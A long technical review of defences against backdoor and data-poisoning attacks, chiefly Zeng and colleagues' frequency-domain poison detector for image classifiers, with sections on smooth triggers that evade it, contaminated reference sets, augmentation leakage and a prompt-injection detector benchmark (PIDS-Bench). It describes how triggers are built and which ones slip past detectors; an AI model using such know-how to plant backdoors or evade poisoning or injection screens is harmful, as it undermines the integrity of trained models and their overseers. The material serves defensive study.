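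A pasted square adds high frequencies for the same reason the white pixel does. The DCT is linear, so the coefficients of an altered image are those of the original plus those of the change, and a small change with sharp edges requires many waves, including high-frequency ones. Faint noise spread over the whole image also adds high frequencies, because it changes neighbouring pixels by unrelated amounts. One of the eight attacks uses an image generator to add a false facial feature, such as a smile. Such generators enlarge a small internal representation into a full picture, which leaves high-frequency traces.

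Zeng and colleagues' explanation for blended triggers is less convincing. The Blend attack lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty over each image, and they attribute the high frequencies to the mixing of two unrelated images. But the DCT is linear, so the blended image's coefficients are a weighted average of the two originals' coefficients, and mixing two smooth photographs can't produce high frequencies that neither had. The high frequencies more likely come from the cartoon's hard outlines. If so, a blended trigger is detectable only when the overlaid picture has sharp edges.

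### Five alterations in place of a trigger

To make synthetic poisons, Zeng and colleagues altered clean images in five ways:

- pasting a white rectangle of random size at a random place
- pasting a rectangle of random size and colour at a random place
- adding random (Gaussian) noise
- drawing shadows of random shape
- adding a faint copy of another image from the same dataset

They then applied the DCT to the originals and the altered copies and trained a neural network to separate the two groups. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 100,000 samples, half clean and half altered. The test set had 20,000, half clean and half containing a real trigger.

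They repeated this with two collections of photographs, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig (faces). Across the 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the detector found an average of 98.5% of the images with triggers.

Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as having no prior knowledge of the trigger, and none of the test triggers appeared in its training data. But they chose alterations that follow the same general methods as the attacks for that very reason. Their version of BadNets, the pasted-square attack published in 2017, uses a white square as its trigger, and one of the alterations is a white rectangle. Another alteration works much like the Blend attack. The tests therefore show that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar kinds of trigger, but they give much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

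### The same training on pixels and on frequencies

As a comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained detectors on the same images without the DCT. They reported recall and overall accuracy, but not the false positive rate. On a test set that is half poisoned, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean images that the detector passes, so

share of clean images passed = 2 × accuracy − recall

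For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the frequency detector's accuracy was 94.10% and its recall 90.50%. Because half the test images were clean, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean images. The same calculation gives 2.3% for all seven triggers tested on CIFAR-10, as expected if every test used the same clean images.

The table gives BadNets results for all three datasets. The false positive rates come from this calculation, and the last column gives the precision at a 1% poison rate, using the earlier formula.

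| Images | Detector's input | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frequencies | 90.5% | 2.3% | 28% |
| GTSRB | Pixels | 17.4% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB | Frequencies | 92.6% | 12.1% | 7% |
| PubFig | Pixels | 72.3% | 66.2% | 1.1% |
| PubFig | Frequencies | 96.9% | 1.5% | 40% |

Picking images at random would give a precision of 1%, so the pixel detectors were useless against BadNets. On face photographs, the pixel detector found 72.3% of the poisoned images but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it did better against some other triggers, finding 72% of images with a watermark trigger and 56% of those with faint noise, but it found none of those with a trigger that altered only a few pixels. The frequency detector found at least 96% of the poisoned images for each of the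 six triggers other than BadNets.

The 98.5% average also makes the frequency detector's results look better than they are. In a training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned with BadNets, the detector would catch about 450 of the poisoned images and wrongly flag about 1,140 clean ones. On traffic signs at the same poison rate, about 13 of every 14 flagged images would be clean.

The reason the DCT helps so much is unclear, since it only rearranges information that the pixels already contain. On the face photographs, Zeng and colleagues used a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Any weighted sum of raw DCT coefficients can also be written as a weighted sum of pixels, so the transform alone allows no new decision rules. Either the DCT made a better rule easier to find during training, or some further processing, such as discarding the coefficients'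 signs, improved detection.

### Choosing the network without real poisons

A linear classifier performed poorly on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 28% of BadNets images and wrongly flagged about 21% of clean ones. In separate tests on face photographs at ten sizes, linear classifiers performed satisfactorily on images wider than about 160 pixels. Larger images have more high-frequency coefficients where a trigger can show up.

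For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues tried networks of increasing size. These are some of the results:

| Network | Accuracy on its training data | Recall, BadNets | Recall, few-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 83.4% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 convolutional layers, medium | 97.2% | 71.7% | 14.6% |
| 3 convolutional layers, large | 98.4% | 75.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 convolutional layers | 98.6% | 77.3% | 82.6% |
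| 6 convolutional layers | 98.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

The last two networks were almost equally good at separating originals from altered copies, yet their recall on BadNets differed by 13 percentage points. The medium network with three layers classified 97% of its training data correctly but missed most images with the few-pixel trigger. Accuracy on synthetic poisons was therefore a poor predictor of recall on real ones.

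Zeng and colleagues picked the six-layer network for its results on the real triggers. A defender with no known poisons could not have compared networks that way and, going by training accuracy, might well have stopped at five layers, or at three.

### Moving the detector to other images

A defender may not have many clean images of the right kind. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector trained on one public dataset would work on another. They also tried tuning it on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies of them, all kept out of the test set. TSRD is a collection of Chinese traffic-sign photographs. The recall figures are for BadNets, and the false positive rates again come from the reported accuracy.

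| Trained on | Tested on | Recall before tuning | False positive rate before tuning | Recall after tuning | False positive rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.6% | 63% | 96.0% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 98.0% | 76% | 89.8% | 25% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 86.8% | 71% | 87.1% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | TSRD | 89.9% | 61% | 89.8% | 29% |

The CIFAR-10 detector had higher recall on German traffic signs than the detector trained on those signs, which found 92.6% of the poisons, but only because it flagged most of the images. The clean traffic signs presumably contain a different mix of frequencies from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so a boundary that suits one dataset is wrong for the other.

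Tuning corrects much of this with little downside, which makes it the most useful result of the transfer tests. Even so, with a false positive rate of 17% and a poison rate of 1%, only about 5% of flagged samples would be poisoned. A defender could not sensibly delete them all, but the detector might still serve as a first screen before a more demanding test.

Tuning also badly hurt detection of one trigger, Blend, on which recall fell from 96% to 46% on GTSRB. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The tuning set may also have contained too few blended images, perhaps 20 if they used the five alterations equally often. But tuning with the same number of images raised the CIFAR-10 detector's recall on Blend from 86% to 92% on TSRD, so a shortage of blended images cannot be the whole explanation. A defender without a real blended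 trigger to test would not have noticed the loss.

Zeng and colleagues also conclude that more training data helps a detector transfer, but the evidence for this is mixed. Before tuning, the detector trained on the combined set had the lowest false positive rate on TSRD. After tuning, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a lower false positive rate than the combined one and the same recall on BadNets.

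### Triggers without high frequencies

The detector relies on the high frequencies that triggers in existing attacks tend to contain, so an attacker who knows this can choose a trigger with few of them. Zeng and colleagues call these smooth triggers and tested their own detector against them. On traffic signs, it found only 55.3% of images with a smooth trigger. The reported F1 score of 0.664 implies a false positive rate of about 11%, close to the 12% in the earlier tests, so the detector missed many triggers but flagged clean images about as often as before.

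One response is to add smooth triggers to the synthetic poisons. Zeng and colleagues first tuned the CIFAR-10 detector on images containing a simple pattern with its high frequencies filtered out. It recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other filtered patterns, apparently because it had learned the one pattern instead of what smooth triggers have in common.

They then tuned the detector on a smooth trigger that was harder to distinguish from clean images, using 20,000 samples, half of them clean. Accuracy on this trigger was lower, at 82.49%, but it now found an average of 89.37% of images with filtered patterns it had never seen.

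To explain this, Zeng and colleagues measured how far different groups of images lay from clean ones in the detector's internal features. Images with the harder trigger were closest. A boundary that separates them from clean images therefore also separates the simpler patterns, which lie farther away. But a boundary drawn around a simple pattern can leave the harder trigger among the clean images.

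This principle is useful for making synthetic poisons, because training on difficult examples can cover easier ones that the defender has not thought of. But the evidence for it is narrow, because all the unseen triggers were filtered patterns weaker than the one used for tuning. The test does not show what would happen with a different kind of smooth trigger, or with one even closer to clean images.

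On traffic signs, the same kind of tuning raised recall on the smooth trigger from 55.3% to 85.5%. The F1 score after tuning implies a false positive rate of about 13%, a small drawback given the gain in recall. Using the detector to screen images before they reached the backdoored model reduced the attack success rate from 97.9% to 41.0% without tuning and to 13.3% with it.

### One poison among the clean images

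All of these tests assume that the images labelled clean are clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested the frequency detector on BadNets with a reference set of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The detector found 99.95% of the poisons when all 100 images were clean, but 3.11% when one of them was a poison.

PatchSearch tolerates far more mislabelled images than this, probably because its synthetic poisons contain the attacker's own trigger and far outnumber the mislabelled images. The frequency detector's training data contains the trigger only by accident, when a poisoned image gets into the reference set. That image then appears once with the label "clean" and at most a few times with the label "poisoned", each time with a further alteration on top. With so few images, the network can easily learn that the trigger square marks an image as clean.

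*META-SIFT* reports only the share of poisons found, so it is not entirely clear what went wrong. The paper compares the 3.11% with 50% for random guessing, but a detector that flagged almost nothing would also score close to zero. The false positive rate would show whether the network had learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean image or merely flagged too few images of any kind, though the detector would be useless in either case.

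Contamination of this kind is easy to cause by accident. If a defender picks 100 images at random from a dataset with a 1% poison rate, the chance of including at least one poison is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it is about 10%. The tuning step that repaired the transferred detectors also used 100 supposedly clean images, so a single poison might do similar damage there, although neither group of researchers tested this.

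Checking the images by eye is unreliable because people miss most clean-label poisons. *META-SIFT* reports that some automatic methods did worse than picking images at random. One of them reconstructs a typical image of each class from the trained model and keeps the images closest to it. Against a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus, every image this method selected was poisoned, while a random selection would have been 90% clean.

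Meta-Sift looks for a way to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisons should follow a different pattern from clean data, so this split should separate the two. To make the selection more reliable, Meta-Sift scores several randomly altered copies of each image and combines the results. In tests, it selected reference sets with no poisons under a wide range of attacks. A defender needs only a small reference set, so Meta-Sift can reject many clean images and still select enough.

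### How the detector fares against later attacks

Other researchers have since tested the frequency detector on triggers it was not designed for. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran it on 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate. Its average AUC was 84.6% (guessing gives 50%), the highest of the five older detectors they compared with their own method.

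AUC varied widely between attacks, from 92% for BadNets and 81% for Blend to 63% for SIG, which adds regular stripes to the image, and 51% for a smooth trigger. The poison rate affected the detector less than it affected several rivals, as expected from a method that judges each image separately.

*BaDExpert* (2023) used the detector to screen inputs to a finished CIFAR-10 model. Screening cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero for BadNets, but only from 83% to 44% for SIG and from 94% to 87% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. It also reduced accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points, because some of them failed the check.

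The AUC figures in the same work look much worse, at 75% even for BadNets. The researchers calculated them on images with added noise, which is one of the five alterations the detector learns to flag. A yes-or-no detector that caught every trigger and flagged half the clean images would score 75%, so false alarms on noisy clean images could explain the low figure.

*3S-Attack* (2025) retested the detector and confirmed its weakness against warping. The detector found at least 99% of BadNets images among traffic signs and animal photographs, but only 6% and 4% of WaNet images. Huang, Ma and colleagues, however, had measured an AUC of 96% for WaNet. A stronger warp in their version of the attack might explain the disagreement, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

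*Don't FREAK Out* (2023) describes another frequency-based detector. It found nearly all the poisons from two attacks that hide their triggers in the frequency domain, with almost no false positives. Against a third attack, which changes low frequencies, recall fell to 90% and the false positive rate rose to 5%. At a 1% poison rate, those rates would give a precision of about 15%.

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) tested a linear classifier on frequency features. Even when it was trained and tested on the same kind of trigger, its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of clean images passed) was 58.7% for one trigger and 86.9% for another, where 50% is chance. It transferred poorly to triggers absent from its training data. This is weak evidence against deeper networks, since the linear classifier was the worst of those Zeng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

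*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses synthetic poisons made from clean images to make a model that several parties build together less sensitive to triggers, rather than to detect poison. It adds noise to the high frequencies of clean images and trains the model on the results. The researchers chose which frequencies to disturb by comparing clean images with images that contained a block of altered pixels. The method may therefore work poorly against smooth triggers, which the detector also misses, although training on altered images need not fail in the same way as a classifier.

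Attacks that barely change an image often leave clearer traces in the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten attacks and found that those that changed the image least, including WaNet, could still be conspicuous in the model's features or weights. Some current detectors use such traces, including Confusion Training, which compares how easily a model fits poisoned and clean samples. In *RPP* (2026), it caught 92.6% of WaNet poisons with a 9.5% false positive rate.

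SCR, the detector Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, did better still. On CIFAR-10, it averaged above 99.5% recall and below 2% false positives across twelve attacks, including WaNet and SIG. None of the eight detectors they compared it with relies on image frequencies.

SCR still needs clean reference images, by default 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 300 images would contain no poisons only about 5% of the time.

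## How a classifier comes to learn the augmentation, and how to test for it

The frequency detector is trained only on clean images and altered copies of them, not on real poisons. It works to the extent that real triggers leave marks similar to those the alterations leave. A CIFAR-10 detector trained the same way on pixels missed almost every pasted square. Any classifier trained on augmented copies can score well by recognising the augmentation while learning little or nothing about the poison. Whether that happens depends mainly on which samples the defender augments.

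### What the best possible classifier would learn

Suppose a classifier has to separate samples labelled 1 from samples labelled 0. Write a(x) for the density of the first group, meaning how often sample x occurs in it, and b(x) for the density of the second. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that with equally large groups the best possible output is

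a(x) / (a(x) + b(x))

This is the share of samples like x that have label 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by b(x) shows that this share depends only on the ratio a(x)/b(x). Unequal group sizes multiply the ratio by a constant, which moves the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of samples.

Now let p be the density of clean data, q the density of poisons, and p_A and q_A the same densities after augmentation A. The ratio that the classifier learns depends on the training data:

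| Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented clean samples | Unaltered clean samples | p_A / p |
| Augmented suspects | Unaltered clean samples | q_A / p |
| Augmented suspects | Augmented clean samples | q_A / p_A |

The ratio p_A/p does not contain q, so a classifier trained this way learns nothing about the poison. It flags a real poison only if that poison resembles an augmented clean sample. If the defender's alteration were identical to the attacker's, p_A would equal q and the classifier would be ideal. The more the two alterations differ, the less the classifier's training accuracy indicates about how well it detects real poisons.

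Augmenting only the suspects mixes two signals, because the ratio splits into two factors:

q_A / p = (q_A / p_A) × (p_A / p)

The first factor comes from the poison and the second from the augmentation. Suppose A blurs images, and a certain blurred picture is twice as common among blurred poisons as among blurred clean images, and 1,000 times as common among blurred clean images as among unaltered ones. The ratio is then 2,000, mostly because of the blur. But a real poison in the training set is sharp, and sharp pictures are rare after blurring, so its second factor might be 1/1,000. Even if its first factor were 100, the ratio would be only 1/10, and the classifier would not flag the poison.

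The problem is usually worse than this, because some of the suspects are clean. If a share s of the suspects are poisons and the rest are ordinary clean samples, the first factor becomes s(q_A/p_A) + (1 − s). When one suspect in ten is a poison, a first factor of 2 falls to 1.1, while the blur's factor stays at 1,000.

When the defender augments both groups alike, p_A/p drops out. If the suspects are clean samples, q equals p, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and even the best classifier does no better than chance. Any real separation must come from a difference that existed before the augmentation. But that difference may not be poison. If the suspects mostly show dogs, or all come from one website, the classifier can learn that instead.

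### The same effects in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a discriminator to tell real photographs from generated images, and a generator to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's output therefore shows what the discriminator has learned to treat as realistic. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) augmented only the real photographs, and the generator began to produce images with the unnatural colours and blanked-out squares of the augmented photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest mix of augmentations raised FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 9.6 to 49.4.

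Zhao and colleagues then augmented both real and generated images while training the discriminator, but trained the generator on its unaltered output. The discriminator classified augmented images with over 90% accuracy, but recognised fewer than 10% of the unaltered generated images as fake. Augmenting both classes had stopped it from using the augmentation to tell them apart, but had not made it work on unaltered images. Good results on augmented copies of both classes therefore don't guarantee good results on the original data. A poison detector would probably not fail as badly, because the generator was adapting to exploit this weakness, whereas most poisons are fixed in advance.

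Augmenting both classes equally can also erase the difference the classifier is supposed to find. Suppose all the poisons are upside-down photographs, and the defender rotates every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees. The two classes then look the same. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, showed that leaving some images unrotated avoids this. If the random rotation is applied to each image with probability r, the differences that depend on orientation shrink to 1 − r of their original size, so they disappear only at r = 1. In their tests, the generator always learned the correct orientation while r stayed below about 0.85. Keeping r below 1 also preserves the differences under many other common augmentations, including cutout, which blanks out part of an image.

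Karras and colleagues' result concerns whole collections of images, whereas a detector has to judge individual images. They point out that an augmentation could turn 90% of images completely black and still leave enough information to compare two collections, since an observer can ignore the black ones. But no classifier could identify which of the black images were poisoned.

### Why augmentation cannot add evidence

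Let Y be 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean sample, let X be the sample, and let A(X) be a copy that the defender makes in the same way whatever Y is. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(Y; A(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much a sample reduces uncertainty about whether it is a poison. Anyone with the original could make the copy, so the copy adds no information about whether the original is a poison. The same is true of 50 copies taken together, so making 50 copies of each of 20 suspects produces a thousand samples but no more evidence about the attack than the 20 suspects contain.

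Augmentation can still help, because a neural network rarely learns all it could from a few images. Training on copies with slightly different crops teaches it that a poison remains a poison when it moves by a few pixels, which makes it less likely to memorise exact positions. The defender supplies that knowledge by choosing the augmentation, and the choice may be wrong. Any information that synthetic poisons add about the attack likewise comes from the defender's guess about what attackers do.

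The inequality no longer applies if the defender blurs only the suspects. A classifier can then infer Y from the blur and separate the two groups perfectly, even when none of the suspects is poisoned. High accuracy in this case is therefore not evidence that the suspects are poisoned.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A defender has 20 suspects, all of them real poisons, and makes 50 cropped, resized and blurred copies of each. These 1,000 copies get the label 1, and 1,000 unaltered clean images get the label 0. The defender trains on 80% of each group and keeps the rest for testing. Each row of the table is the confusion matrix from one test:

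| Test | Poisons flagged | Poisons passed | Clean flagged | Clean passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the copies | 198 | 2 | 2 | 198 | 99% |
| Split by original | 190 | 10 | 2 | 198 | 97% |
| Unaltered real poisons | 6 | 194 | 2 | 198 | 51% |
| Augmented clean images | 190 | 10 | 186 | 14 | 51% |

With the random split, each test copy has about 40 copies of the same suspect in the training data, so the classifier could get its excellent results by recognising those suspects.

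In the second test, the defender retrains on copies of 16 suspects and tests on copies of the other four. Accuracy falls by only two points, so memorising the suspects explains little of the first result. But this split cannot expose the artefact, because the test copies are blurred too. Copies of only four suspects are also much weaker evidence than 200 separate poisons would be.

The third test uses 200 other poisons from the same attack, exactly as they appear in the training set, and recall drops to 3%. The fourth test keeps the copies of the four held-out suspects but applies the same augmentation to the 200 clean test images, and the classifier flags 93% of these clean images.

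Rearranging the last three tests shows what the classifier has learned. These are the shares that it flags:

| | Unaltered | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1% | 93% |
| Poisons | 3% | 95% |

Augmenting an image raises its chance of being flagged by 92 percentage points, while poisoning it raises that chance by only two. A working detector would flag poisoned images far more often than clean ones, and augmentation would have little effect on either rate.

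Suppose the defender trusts the results from the split by original and runs the classifier on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The classifier would flag 495 clean images, as expected, but only about 15 poisons instead of the expected 475. Its precision would be 3% rather than 49%.

### When the alteration matches the real anomaly

The ratio p_A/p implies that a detector trained on altered clean data succeeds only if the alteration resembles what the detector later has to find. Research on anomaly detection has tested this directly. Anomaly detectors are trained on ordinary images to find unusual ones, and many methods use altered copies of the ordinary images as stand-ins for the unusual ones. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) compared three such methods on 420 tasks.

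In some of the tasks, the researchers made the anomalies themselves, so they knew how well each augmentation matched them. The table gives AUC on CIFAR-10 for DeepSAD. This method trains a network to place the features of ordinary images close to a central point and those of altered copies far from it.

| Alteration in training | Blanked-out patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Different kind of object |
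|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked-out patch | 99.9% | 58.0% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Flipped image | 72.7% | 87.6% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Inverted colours | 67.4% | 65.9% | 97.3% | 69.5% |

A detector trained on blanked-out patches found other blanked-out patches almost perfectly but did little better than chance on flipped images. The last column is closer to ordinary use because its anomalies are unaltered pictures of other things, such as birds among aeroplanes. Detectors trained on any of the three alterations scored below 70% on these.

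Augmentation that poorly matches the anomalies can be worse than none. Yoo and colleagues tested 13 kinds of augmentation with another method, which reconstructs images and flags those it reconstructs badly. The anomalies had blanked-out patches. Compared with no augmentation, the three kinds that alter a small region improved the method, and nine made it significantly worse. The patches in the anomalies averaged about 19% of the image's width, and training with the same operation but patches of 60% or more was worse than using no augmentation.

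Detection can also improve on average while getting worse for some kinds of anomaly. With aeroplanes as the ordinary images and rotated aeroplanes as the stand-ins, DeepSAD became better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which were easy to detect without augmentation. Adding synthetic poisons of one kind could similarly make a detector worse at finding another kind.

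One possible solution is to fit the augmentation to the data. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) describes ST-SSAD, a method that uses unlabelled data that includes anomalies. It adjusts the size and shape of a darkened patch, or the angle of a rotation, until the clean images and their altered copies together resemble the unlabelled data. ST-SSAD had the highest AUC in 16 of 18 tasks with photographed digits and in 9 of 23 tasks with industrial defects.

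ST-SSAD can only adjust the operation that the defender gives it. For oil stains on tiles, its AUC was 55.4%, compared with 83.7% when the patches varied at random. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to oil being brighter than the tile, whereas the patches always darken it. But the random patches darkened the tile too, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps tuning settled on one unsuitable shape, while random variation covered a wider range. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, reports the same sensitivity to the choice of augmentation in time series, such as sensor readings, and extends self-tuning to them.

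Tuning on a poisoned dataset would probably be harder. At a poison rate of 0.5%, only one in every 200 unlabelled samples would be poisoned, so the poisons would have little influence on the tuning. An attacker can also deliberately choose a trigger that doesn't resemble common augmentations, whereas scratches and oil stains are accidental.

### Hard negatives that work only on their own kind

A classifier can also learn the style of examples that a defender adds to reduce false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model disregard its instructions. These detectors screen inputs to a finished model rather than look for poisoned training data, but the same question arises about examples added to their training sets.

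The detectors often flagged harmless text about security. To correct this, Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives (harmless prompts with wording typical of attacks) to the training data and retrained two detectors five times each. They then measured false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts that don't overlap with the training data. The curated set contains 600 prompts written for the benchmark to sound like attacks. The external set contains 872 prompts on similar topics from public collections.

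| Detector | Harmless prompts | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | External | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | External | 46.1% | 39.0% |

On both sets together, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 38% to 18%, but almost all of the improvement was on prompts that resembled the added ones. DistilBERT's smaller gain on external prompts was not statistically significant across the five runs. Increasing the number of hard negatives of the same kind from 100 to 419 produced no clear trend in the external rates.

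The detectors probably learned from the new examples what the curated prompts look like, without changing how they judge harmless text in general. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives drawn from the external collections, so the experiment does not show that the approach has to fail, only that a detector can get a nearly perfect result on one source without improving on another.

Part of the remaining problem came from the form of the prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of external prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a", compared with 25% of other external prompts. The source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect.

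The way the benchmark was built suggests another possible cause. The language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote every public prompt in the main set of harmless text, whereas many of the attacks came from public datasets, apparently in their original wording. This resembles one-sided augmentation, and a detector might have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmless text. The evidence for this is mixed. Among the three public collections behind the external prompts, DeBERTa had its highest false positive rate, 37%, on a collection of real users' messages that contributed no harmless text to its training. But DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of the harmless text from an outside medical collection, so an unfamiliar source is not enough to cause false alarms.

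### Checks on the training data

The simplest precaution is to augment both classes alike, with the same operations at the same strength, the same number of copies per original, and every file saved the same way. If the augmented copies are compressed JPEG files and the clean images are not, the compression alone can reveal the label. Equal treatment prevents the classifier from using such marks, but it can't remove differences in subject or source between suspect and clean samples. Based on the GAN results, it may also help to include some unaltered samples from both classes.

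A defender can test the procedure by replacing the suspects with randomly chosen clean samples. The classifier then has no poison to detect, so its accuracy on copies of new originals should be close to 50%. If accuracy is much higher, the procedure is introducing a difference that lets the classifier predict the labels. This test needs no poisoned samples, but it will miss any irrelevant feature that the real suspects share and the random samples lack.

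A defender can't treat clean samples and synthetic poisons identically when the alteration is what defines a poison. The defender can instead give some clean samples a sham alteration, which repeats the editing without the part that is supposed to matter. For PatchSearch, this would mean pasting in harmless patches of the same range of sizes. For added words, it might mean inserting a harmless phrase of the same length.

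If the classifier labels the sham samples clean, it has not simply learned to recognise editing. It may still have learned some other difference between the sham samples and the synthetic poisons, such as brighter colours in the pasted triggers. It is safer to test with sham samples before training on them, because if attackers also paste patches, training the classifier to ignore paste marks could reduce recall.

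### Splitting by original

Keeping all copies of a sample on the same side of the split prevents the classifier from scoring well just by recognising a sample it has already seen. This made little difference in the invented example, but it can make a large difference elsewhere. Medical researchers often use SMOTE, which creates extra examples of a rare condition by interpolating between real patients' records. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that doing this before splitting the data can put artificial records in the training set that closely match real ones in the test set. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the data was split before SMOTE was applied.

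*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, includes a control that helps to isolate the cause. The control kept the same faulty order of steps but replaced SMOTE with class weights, which make errors on the rare class count for more without creating new records. Only SMOTE inflated the scores.

Removing exact duplicates is not enough. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) uses patient records that can differ by only one or two symptoms, so it splits the data first, keeps related records together and checks how similar the training and test records are. Web images need the same care, because two files with different names may be crops of one photograph.

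Splitting the data by original sample still leaves the augmentation's artefact in both the training and test sets. *PIDS-Bench* keeps all rewritten versions of a prompt in the same split, yet DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on test examples that GPT-4o-mini had generated from templates and 0.983 on those from real sources. Shire and Kim attribute the difference to the uniform style of the generated text, which this grouping doesn't remove. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, also warns that a model may overfit the characteristics of augmented data, and that a test set containing augmented data will hide this.

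### Holding out a type of augmentation

A defender can train on cropped and blurred copies, then test on copies with added noise. If the classifier has learned the marks of blurring, it should flag far fewer of the noisy suspects. In the anomaly table, for example, AUC fell from 99.9% to 58.0% when the alteration changed. For text, the defender might train on paraphrases and test on translations.

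Recall may also drop because the new operation destroyed the trigger. High recall is not conclusive either, because many image operations end by resizing and re-saving the file, which can leave similar marks whatever came before. Putting clean samples through the new operation as well helps to tell these cases apart. If the classifier flags many of them, it is reacting to marks that the operations share.

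### Scoring unaltered data at a realistic poison rate

The test closest to actual use runs the classifier on samples exactly as they occur in the training set. A classifier that relies on the augmentation will perform badly, as in the invented example, because these samples lack the marks that augmentation leaves. A good result shows that the classifier can find the poisons in the test, whatever features it uses. It is little evidence that the classifier would detect other attacks, or poisons made by an attacker who knows how the detector works.

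The main obstacle is a shortage of real poisons. If a defender holds back four of 20 confirmed poisons and the classifier catches all four, a true recall as low as 47% would still produce that result 5% of the time. Making 50 copies of each would not narrow the range of plausible recall values, because the test would still contain only four independent poisons.

The false positive rate is easier to measure because clean samples are usually plentiful, but the test needs many of them. If the classifier flags none of 200 clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At a poison rate of 0.5%, precision would then be only 25%, even if the classifier caught every poison. If it flags none of 10,000 clean images, the upper limit on the false positive rate falls to about 0.03%, and precision would be at least 94% under the same assumptions.

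The defender then has to recalculate precision for the expected poison rate. Shire and Kim did the equivalent calculation for prompt injection. At the threshold where DeBERTa's F1 was almost 0.99 on a roughly balanced test set, its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was.

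## Scoring a sample by how the model reacts to its augmented copies

Probing compares a model's response to each sample with its response to augmented copies of that sample, so it requires no separate poison classifier. All samples go through the same augmentation, so the traces it leaves can't identify the poisoned samples by themselves. The evidence comes from the model, which the defender trains on the whole suspect dataset, including the other poisoned samples with the same trigger.

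It is hard to know which response indicates a poisoned sample. Some methods flag samples whose features or predictions change unusually much under augmentation, while others flag samples whose predictions change unusually little. Both approaches have detected the BadNets attack, using different transformations.

### Measuring how far the features move

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, look for large changes. They train a model on the suspect data so that it learns the backdoor, then give each training image x the score

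Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

where f gives the model's features and τ is a transformation. In their main tests, τ rotates the image by a random angle and shifts it. They call the score feature consistency towards transformations, or FCT, although a high value means that the features are inconsistent.

Suppose an attacker pastes the same small grid into the corner of many different photographs and labels them all "aeroplane". Because the grid stays the same while the objects vary, the model fits the grid very closely and places all the poisoned photographs in one cluster, whatever they show. Rotating a poisoned photograph of a cat disrupts the grid, so the photograph's features move from the poison cluster to somewhere near the other cats. A clean cat photograph's features also move when it is rotated, but not as far.

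If this explanation is right, clean-label poisons should be harder to detect. When the attacker adds the trigger only to real aeroplanes, a poison that loses its trigger still looks like an aeroplane, so its features should move only a short distance. In the clean-label tests, the scores of poisons and clean images overlapped at first. Chen and colleagues fixed this by training the model a little longer with an extra objective that pushes the average features of different classes apart. This also increased the distance between the poisons and the clean images of the same class from 0.25 to 4.96, and the scores then separated.

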